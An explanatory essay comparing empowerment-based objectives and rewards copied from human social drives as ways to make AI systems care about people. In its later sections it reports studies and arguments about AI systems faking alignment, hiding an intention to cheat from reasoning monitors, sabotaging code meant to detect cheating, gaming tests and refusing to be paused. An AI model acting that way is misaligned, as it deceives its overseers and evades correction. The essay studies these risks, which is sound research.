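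Cannell had raised a related problem in his post. Some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but you can't work out which, so a sensible measure shouldn't treat that money as yours. He suggested counting only futures that the agent could realistically reach with its limited ability to compute. That would solve the problem with the box if the AI also had an accurate model of what the person understands. The measure would then be closer to her ability to achieve her goals than to channel capacity.

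He also argued that any flaw in an AI that empowers people would equally hamper an AI that empowers itself. The box is a counterexample, since a selfish AI that knew the key could choose any future it liked. Empowering somebody else is harder because the AI has to judge what that person knows.

The commenter also pointed out that people sometimes want less power, a problem that a better measure of empowerment wouldn't solve. People may want others to have some power, fear that power would corrupt them, or prefer not to be able to destroy the sun with a typing error.

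### A choice to die

JenniferRM, another commenter, asked what the AI would do if she decided, after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems, that she wanted to die. Cannell agreed that an AI devoted to her empowerment would never want her to give up. He added that she might by then be powerful enough to ignore it, and that an AI serving humanity as a whole might accept some deaths. She replied that the design had failed if she had to overpower or negotiate with the AI to get something she might validly want.

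Later in the discussion, Cannell argued that preventing suicide counts in the proposal's favour. He imagined Bob, a contented man who becomes suicidal when a cosmic ray causes a tumour in his brain. Before the tumour, Bob would want someone to intervene, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure if one were available. Cannell concluded that an AI acting on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer would also prevent suicide.

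Bob's case is a good reason to offer treatment, and most people would want an AI to do so. But it doesn't settle what the AI should do when a person's decision has no such cause, and one commenter pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia. An AI with an empowerment objective would act the same way in both cases because the objective ignores the person's reasons. So this objection also holds, at least for a considered choice.

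### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Researchers have built simple assistants that try to increase a person's options. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a person trapped among blocks too heavy for them to move. A helper could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. It either tried to infer the goal from the person's movements or increased the person's empowerment, which it estimated by sampling 1,000 possible paths and counting the distinct results.

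The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials:

| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1 steps) | 100% (1.91 steps) |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
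| Treats every cell as a possible goal | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

The helper that inferred the goal failed when it put a block on top of the goal, because the person then waited beside the block and gave the helper no further clue. The empowerment helper avoided this problem, but people took longer to reach the goal. Increasing empowerment was therefore a good choice when the helper was likely to be wrong about the goal, but a worse one when it could work the goal out.

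Du and colleagues also tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which players use thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could override a player's commands but couldn't see the flags. The researchers rewarded one version of the copilot for successful landings and gave the other the same reward plus a small bonus for empowerment. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment one, which made the craft slower and steadier.

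When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A commenter on Cannell's post took this as evidence that human empowerment is not safe to maximise. Cannell replied that the copilot worked with the right settings and that the game was too short to be informative, since landing safely would be the most empowering plan if the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead.

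He is probably right about the fuel, but the bonus didn't measure the player's control. The program moved the lander at random ten times from its current position and calculated how widely the end points varied. A hovering lander scores well whoever is steering it, so even in a longer game the copilot could take over completely without losing any of the bonus.

### A helper in the doorway

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn just by watching another agent, and they used three measures of that agent's choice. Discrete choice is the number of states the agent can reach within n steps, entropic choice is the entropy of its state after n steps, and immediate choice is the entropy of its next action.

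In the first test, a leader agent could reach an apple only if a helper agent stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper stood on the switch when it looked far enough ahead, even though it had no information about the apple. It gave the leader no useful help when it had a short horizon and discounted the future heavily.

In the second test, the door was always open and the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. With a long horizon, the helper kept out of the leader's way. With a short horizon but a high discount factor, so that the leader's later choices still counted, the helper blocked the entrance to the corridor, because a dead end offers few places to go and entering it would have reduced the leader's choices.

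The longer horizon worked because the leader could walk back out of the corridor. It could reach any part of this small grid within 12 steps, so entering the corridor didn't reduce its empowerment, whereas blocking the corridor did. Looking further ahead wouldn't help if the leader wanted to do something irreversible, such as spend its savings or have a child.

The right horizon also depended on the method. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du's method on the same two tests at horizons from 1 to 12. The agent opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the corridor clear only at 1 and 2, so it passed both tests only at 2.

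In a harder game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The researchers rewarded their helper for the leader's immediate choice, and it became about as useful as a helper rewarded for the apples themselves. However, they calculated the leader's choice directly from its program, which nobody could do with a person.

These measures also count things that aren't control. If a faulty wire lights one of two lamps at random, entropic choice is 1 bit even though empowerment is zero. Immediate choice is higher for an undecided agent than for one that knows exactly where it is going.

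### Counting what people actually do

Myers and colleagues use a measure they call effective empowerment:

E = E<sub>π</sub>[Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> I(A<sub>t</sub>; S<sup>+</sup> | s<sub>t</sub>)]

A<sub>t</sub> is the person's action at time t, S<sup>+</sup> is a state at a randomly chosen later time, and γ is the discount factor. E<sub>π</sub> is the average over how the person and the assistant actually behave, whereas ordinary empowerment takes the maximum over everything the person could do.

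The change would solve the problem of the locked panel of tortures, which adds nothing to effective empowerment because nobody would press the buttons. But suppose a person has two open doors and always takes the left one. She has 1 bit of empowerment but no effective empowerment, since her choice is never in doubt. An assistant could raise her effective empowerment by making her less sure which door she wants, so the change makes Steiner's worry about reshaping people more serious.

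Myers and colleagues prove that, for a long enough horizon, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average reward. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees some benefit on average. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach any state and that the possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Real people's goals aren't spread evenly, and someone with an unusual goal may get little reward even when the average is high.

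Their assistant learns to predict later states twice, with and without information about the person's action, and receives a reward when the action improves the prediction. They tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a program trained to imitate human players in place of a person:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Du's method | Random assistant |
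|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Teams with the effective empowerment assistant earned the most reward in all three kitchens, but the assistant that inferred the reward was a weak comparison. It did about as well as a random assistant in two kitchens and much worse than the random one in Cramped Room. In one example from Coordination Ring, the empowerment assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, following its partner's lead instead of filling a second pot that was nearly full.

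### A coding assistant that stops early

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. They reasoned that predictable text gives a programmer little influence over the finished program, so the assistant should write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

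The training examples came from existing programs, each cut off at a random point. A language model then estimated how likely each following piece of text was. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. Multiplying these gives the continuation a probability of 0.95 after one piece, 0.90 after two, 0.81 after three and 0.32 after four. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

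In simulations, another language model played the programmer. With the smallest of the three assistants they trained, it solved more than twice as many problems as with the best alternative. Ellis and colleagues then compared the assistant with an untrained one, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, in a study with 18 people:

| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
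| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 people (78%) said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. Ellis and colleagues give a probability of 0.015 that chance alone would produce so large a majority for their assistant. The probability of a majority that large for either assistant is about 0.03, so the evidence is a little weaker than it looks.

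People in the study liked an assistant that made fewer, shorter suggestions, but this doesn't show that empowerment was the reason. A designer who had never heard of empowerment might also tell an assistant to stop when it is unsure. The method replaces empowerment with an upper bound, which is how unpredictable the programmer's next piece of text is, and typing mistakes are unpredictable too. Since the assistant only completes text that the programmer would probably have written anyway, the experiment can't test what happens when a person's wishes conflict with her options. Ellis and colleagues tested the method only on competitive programming problems.

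### More than one person

All these assistants had one person to serve, or a program in place of one. Suppose instead that two people share a corridor of 16 cells, and that a helper can slide a wall between them. Each person can reach every cell on their own side:

| Cells on each side | First person | Second person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 6 bits |
| 12 and 4 | 3.58 bits | 2 bits | 5.58 bits |
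| 15 and 1 | 3.91 bits | 0 bits | 3.91 bits |

A helper that served only the first person would leave the second with a single cell. A helper that maximised the two people's total empowerment would put the wall in the middle, but only because empowerment is a logarithm. If it counted cells instead, as discrete choice does, all three wall positions would score 16.

Adding up people's empowerment in bits isn't always fair. If a tool would give a skilled person 3 more bits and an unskilled person 1, the total is higher when the skilled person gets it, even if she already has far more. The total also includes power over other people. Giving one person a key to another's door would give her an extra bit, and the AI might count that as a gain for the pair if it expected her to leave the door unlocked.

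Franzmeyer and colleagues ran one experiment with two consumers. At each step, a helper received one unit of each of three resources and divided them between the consumers, each of which wanted only two of the three. When the helper divided the resources at random, the consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time. When it maximised their choice, they failed 7% to 8% of the time, about the same as with a helper trained on their preferences. But the helper always had enough to give each consumer something it wanted, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when one person can gain only if another loses.

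Cannell suggests that an AI should empower humanity broadly, perhaps by treating everyone as one large coordinated agent, but he says he isn't sure how to combine people's empowerment. Myers and colleagues warn designers to be careful about whose empowerment they maximise, given past inequalities of power. Someone could also reverse the sign of their objective and use the assistant to weaken political opponents.

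In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI manage the combined long-term power of all the people it affects. They studied the idea in simple example situations and a small simulated grid. They expect such an AI to accept correction, avoid irreversible changes, and ask for confirmation before making one. They think this might be safer than giving an AI some other external reward to maximise.

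Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to sometimes manipulate people's beliefs, shift power from one person to another, and refuse to be paused. They say it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, since the AI would do these things only when they increased the combined power of humans. But someone who lost power to increase the total would have a reason to object. Cannell had argued that an AI seeking your empowerment would want to give you power over itself, but this AI would let people pause it only if it calculated that the pause wouldn't reduce their power overall, and that calculation could be wrong. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could give the AI a convenient but inaccurate world model, particularly of how people behave, and they call for tests with real people before anyone relies on the idea.

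## Designing an AI's reward from human social drives

Designers could try to build an AI that cares about people in the way that people sometimes care about each other, instead of giving it a formula for people's power. If human kindness followed from a single principle, they could program that principle and expect kindness to result, but if it depends on specific innate cues and rewards, they will have to find out which ones produce it.

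Cannell needs the second approach too, because he treats empathy, love and altruism as exceptions to empowerment. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, he and Byrnes agree that researchers should try to understand human social instincts well enough to write them into an AI's code, and that the code would probably involve proxy matching. They disagree about how hard this will be. Byrnes expects around thirty innate social reactions and guesses that Cannell has about five in mind. If any two reactions can interact, designers would have to understand 10 pairs for five reactions, but 435 for thirty.

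Byrnes also thinks that most of the existing neuroscience of morality and emotion doesn't answer the questions a programmer would ask. Cannell expects this research to help about as much as neuroscience has helped deep learning. He accepts that finding these mechanisms, then testing and improving them in simulated worlds, is a big research project.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues for giving AIs human-like social drives because if humans can bring about a good future, AIs that are similar enough to humans probably can too, and if humans can't, we are in trouble whatever we build. But people have so far managed their affairs in large groups whose members can restrain one another. An AI with ordinary human motives and far more power than anyone else would be harder to restrain.

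### Does empathy need its own reward?

Designers might not have to copy any social drive if empathy develops by itself. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that it does, because a brain that has learned to dislike its own pain will also dislike similar situations, including other people's pain. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*, pointing out that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that resemble each other, such as tofu and feta.

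Suppose a girl grazes her knee, and her value function then assigns −1 to the sight of another child's grazed knee. Seeing it causes her no pain, so the actual reward is zero. If each sighting moves her estimate halfway to zero, it shrinks to −0.5, then −0.25, and after ten sightings to about −0.001. Her sympathy will last only if the sight triggers a real negative reward.

This argument seems right for a brain, which never stops learning. But an AI that stopped learning early enough would keep the mistaken −1, so it could retain Millidge's kind of empathy even if a child would lose it.

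### From seeing a person to sharing a feeling

A social reward has to respond to what someone else feels, but the genome can't specify which neurons will come to represent that. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a way round the problem:

1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices, touch and ways of moving. Any of them can switch on a shared signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem, which means roughly "I am thinking of another person".
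2. A learning circuit finds out which thoughts tend to occur when this signal is on. Those thoughts can then switch it on by themselves, so you can feel for a friend who is in another country.
3. When a detector responds, it also draws attention to its cause, and the circuit learns mainly at such moments. If a spider appears while you are daydreaming about a singer, you learn to be nervous of spiders and not of the singer.
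4. The signal for another person briefly turns attention away from the state of your own body. If your cortex represents a feeling at that moment, the brainstem treats it as the other person's.
5. A further circuit converts that feeling into a reward, depending on whether the person seems to be a friend or an enemy and on how important they seem.

The last step amounts to something like

r = a · f · v,

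where v is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is how strongly your body reacts to the person, which reflects their importance to you. If a friend's pain has a v of −0.8, and f is 1 and a is 0.5, the reward is −0.4. The same pain in an enemy, with an f of −1, gives +0.4. The formula simplifies what Byrnes describes in words. He expects a change of sign to switch on different behaviour as well as reversing the reward.

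Byrnes is confident about the first two steps and fairly confident about the next two, but he calls the final circuit speculative and oversimplified at best. He published a third version of the sketch in May 2026. To find the signal in the second step's lesson, he suggests tracing where the innate face detector sends its output and testing each destination in turn.

### Four rewards from one circuit

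In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four rewards, according to whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you:

| Reward | Trigger | What follows | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | A friend, or someone you admire, seems happy or unhappy | You share the pleasure or displeasure | You avoid the person, or cheer them up against their wishes |
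| Approval | The same person has good or bad feelings about you | Pleasure or displeasure | Flattery, lying and avoiding blame |
| Schadenfreude | An enemy seems to suffer | Pleasure | Cruelty |
| Provocation | An enemy is upset and thinking about you | Pleasure | Picking fights |

The division between friends and enemies may be too neat. A commenter on *Social drives 1* observed that people can feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier and can admire a competitor they dislike. Byrnes replied to a similar comment on *Social drives 2* that the same person may seem like a friend when you notice one thing about them and like an enemy when you notice another, and that you can switch quickly between the two. This would explain compassion for the soldier, but until someone can measure f independently, the theory can fit nearly any mixture of feelings.

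An AI's designers could fix f so that everyone counts as a friend. The AI would then feel no spite, and Byrnes thinks it could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But in his circuit, a person recognises a feeling in somebody else by using their own capacity for that feeling. An AI without spite might therefore misread spiteful people, so he suspects that it would need a very small amount, perhaps only during training.

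### Helping, looking away or ceasing to care

Sympathy looks like the obvious drive to copy, yet it rewards the end of your own distress, and helping is only one way to end it. Suppose a close friend has had a stroke and can't look after himself. The numbers from the earlier example give the following rewards, before counting the effort of helping:

| Response | What changes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
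| Do nothing | Nothing | −0.4 |
| Help him, so that he suffers less | v rises to −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Think about something else | The circuit doesn't respond | 0 |
| Come to see him as unimportant | a falls to 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Convince yourself that he is content | v seems to be 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Come to see him as an enemy | f falls to −0.5 | +0.2 |

Helping earns less reward than any way of ceasing to care. The numbers are invented, and helping would earn more if it made the sufferer happy, but nobody can make every sufferer happy. *Social drives 1* describes all these forms of avoidance and adds one more, in which you stop seeing the sufferer as a person. Byrnes thinks people do all of these, usually without realising it.

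Strengthening the drive could make matters worse. Byrnes compares the choice to finding litter in a park: you might pick up a single wrapper, but if someone has emptied a skip of rubbish, you sit somewhere else. A person who finds other people's distress overwhelming may therefore help less than someone who finds it mildly unpleasant, while someone who isn't bothered by it at all has no reason to help.

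Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever stay with a suffering friend than that they avoid one. He suggests that anxiety forces them to pay attention, that they like to think of themselves as compassionate because others admire compassion, and that love and a general interest in other people also contribute. If so, human kindness comes from several drives that compensate for each other's flaws, and an AI with only the most obviously kind drive might behave worse than most people.

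Because sympathy responds to how people feel, it can also motivate harmful actions, such as slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink or stopping a struggle that means a lot to someone. The empowerment objective had the opposite fault, since it protected people's options even when this reduced their enjoyment. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval usually prevents people from acting on such sympathetic impulses. Sympathy can also lead someone to help one person in a way that harms another, and people can exploit it by pretending to suffer.

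An AI would probably also have more trouble than a person judging how others feel. People tend to assume that others feel as they would themselves until experience corrects them. This works tolerably well because humans have similar bodies and needs. An AI that did not mind being interrupted or copied might have to learn nearly everything about what hurts people, and it would make mistakes in the meantime.

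An AI with a reward based on human social drives might also feel sympathy for the wrong things. Byrnes thinks Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA, made this mistake. In the comments on *Reward Function Design* (2025), he raises the possibility that an AI could have compassion for other AIs but none for humans.

### The wish for approval

Byrnes now thinks Approval Reward explains much status-seeking. It also makes people want credit for helping those they like, and want to live by their standards. In *Social drives 2*, he also blames it for bureaucrats who pretend not to know about a problem and employees who tell the boss what he wants to hear. An AI with the same drive could easily end up flattering people.

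The drive doesn't favour any particular standards. Thirteen-year-olds tend to copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, because the older teenagers seem more important to them. Whether an AI adopted decent standards would depend on whom it admired, and it might lose interest in human opinion if people came to seem slow and unimportant.

Powerful people often surround themselves with flatterers. Byrnes says this is partly because praise is pleasant and they can choose their company, and partly because other people are more eager for the approval of someone important. An AI more powerful than any ruler could also choose its admirers, or persuade people to admire it.

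An advantage of approval as a reward is that it can work even when nobody is there to give it. You can get a weaker version of the reward by imagining how a friend would see you, and Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day. He thinks pride is this imagined approval. Someone who is proud of being honest gets the reward while telling the truth, whatever happens afterwards, so the reward doesn't encourage her to scheme for a distant result.

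Pride may therefore give people some reason to behave well in secret. Byrnes thinks it clearly does in the short term, because a secret misdeed still resembles earlier ones that people discovered. He is less sure that the effect lasts in someone who keeps getting away with it. Commenting on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he said he had "strong concerns" that Approval Reward would not work in an AI with general human-level abilities, although he couldn't prove it.

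### Rewards for thoughts

Most reward functions in machine learning depend only on what an agent visibly does. Byrnes argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that this makes it impossible to penalise lying as such, because a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an AI gains 1 unit of reward from a lie and loses 5 if it is caught. Lying then raises its expected reward whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in five, so the AI would learn to be honest where people check its work carefully and to deceive them elsewhere.

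Human social drives differ because a thought can trigger them. *Reward Function Design* illustrates this with a button that would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and, in exchange, get Byrnes's wife a small bubble tea. The aliens are so far away that no signal from them could ever reach Earth, and nobody would find out. Byrnes wouldn't press the button, because thinking about the aliens' suffering would be unpleasant in itself.

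But he has never met an alien, so by the argument about the grazed knee, this reaction should fade. Byrnes's explanation is that the circuit for recognising other people keeps responding to thoughts but learns only when a person is physically present, so harming people who are far away can't train it to ignore distant people.

Pausing the learning also preserves mistakes. If an AI's values keep adjusting to its reward, they will eventually fit every flaw in the reward. Byrnes gives the example of an AI rewarded by human feedback that kidnaps people's families to make them give good feedback. If the adjustment stops early, the values depend on which experiences came first, and it is unclear how they would apply to anything new. Byrnes says he has no solution to this dilemma.

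A reward for thoughts also gives an agent a reason to disguise its thoughts. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a language model that wrote out its reasoning before it acted. When they penalised it for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to leave the intention out and often went on cheating. Written reasoning is easier to disguise than the internal signals Byrnes has in mind, but people do something similar when they persuade themselves that a suffering friend is fine.

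### From the year 0 to the year 2000

Cannell wants to test AIs in closed simulated worlds whose inhabitants don't know what a computer is, so that the AIs won't realise they are in a simulation or try to escape. Byrnes supports such tests as an extra layer of protection. But he worries that a training method which produces kind AIs in a simulation could produce unkind ones in the real world, because the two would differ in so many ways.

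Cannell replied in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* that humans have already passed a test of this kind. People born in the year 2000 grew up in a very different world from people born in the year 0, yet this seems to have made little difference to whether they care about others. He thinks a useful method for making AIs kind should cope with a change that mild.

The comparison supports copying innate drives, since roughly the same genome has produced generous people in both periods, but it has also produced cruelty in both. Many Romans loved their own children and enjoyed watching slaves die in the arena. In Byrnes's terms, their society influenced who counted as a friend, or even as a person. The drives alone didn't guarantee kindness to everybody, and an AI's designers would presumably want its kindness to extend to more people than the Romans' did.

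The comparison also concerns people who grew up in the world where they lived, so it suggests that the same drives can produce kind people when learning starts afresh in a new society. If designers trained an AI in a simulation and then released that same AI, it would be more like an adult Roman who suddenly found himself in a modern city.

An AI would differ from people most in its abilities. A Roman and a modern person have similar brains, live for decades, and depend on others for food and company. An AI might be able to copy itself, think much faster than people, and get by without their help. It might also be able to change its own reward. People already do this in a small way, for example when someone with an alcohol problem takes disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. An AI that found human suffering distressing could go much further and change its reward so that suffering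 no longer distressed it, and two thousand years of human history contain no example of a person who could do that.

### What models learned from cheating

Even a correct reward can teach an AI the wrong goal if the training environment doesn't distinguish that goal from the intended one. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents from scratch on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward had always been for reaching the coin, but going right had worked equally well during training.

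Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied flawed rewards in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. One trick made the program stop early and report success, so it seemed to have passed tests that never ran.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. It also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to the training tasks. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, and reasoned about harmful goals. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still behaved badly as an agent on longer tasks. Byrnes worries about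 this sort of failure with simulated test worlds.

The researchers then added a training instruction telling the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The reward and the cheating were almost the same in both cases, so what the model learned about itself must have depended on what the cheating meant in context. A plausible explanation is that in human writing, people who break rules in one way often break them in others, whereas following an instruction to cheat is a form of obedience.

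In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Jan Betley and colleagues found a similar effect without using rewards. They trained a language model on examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them, and the model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. It hardly ever did so if the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

These results support Byrnes's warning that a small flaw in a reward can do widespread damage. They also complicate his programme, because a reward function doesn't determine an AI's values by itself. Even an exact copy of human social drives might fail if the AI understood its training differently from how a child understands growing up.

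### Language models and brain-like learners

The results may not carry over to the AI that Byrnes is planning for, because he expects future AI to learn more like a brain. Its world model and value function would start out blank, and it would keep learning from its reward throughout its life. A language model, by contrast, learns to predict an enormous amount of human text before it undergoes reinforcement learning. One commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* suggested that the model learns a range of possible behaviours from the text and the reward then selects among them.

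On that view, MacDiarmid's model took its dishonest character from the many in its training text. A learner that started out blank would have no such character to adopt, and permission to cheat would have no effect until it could understand instructions. That permission, the remedy that worked best on the language model, might do little for a brain-like one, at least early in its life. A brain-like model would also have no human text to give it a rough idea of kindness, so its designers would depend more on getting the reward right.

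Byrnes therefore considers today's language models much easier to align than the agents he expects. But in *Reward Function Design*, he says that his argument about lying and getting caught applies equally to future language models if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning rather than from text.

Another commenter, on the LessWrong version of *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, doubted that any single reward, however well designed, would be safe for a very capable agent, because strong optimisation tends to push towards extreme solutions. Byrnes agrees that the strengths of the drives would need adjusting by trial and error. People vary in the strength of each drive, and he thinks those at either extreme tend to suffer for it. He doesn't know how to predict good settings in advance, and the AI he has in mind doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test settings on it.
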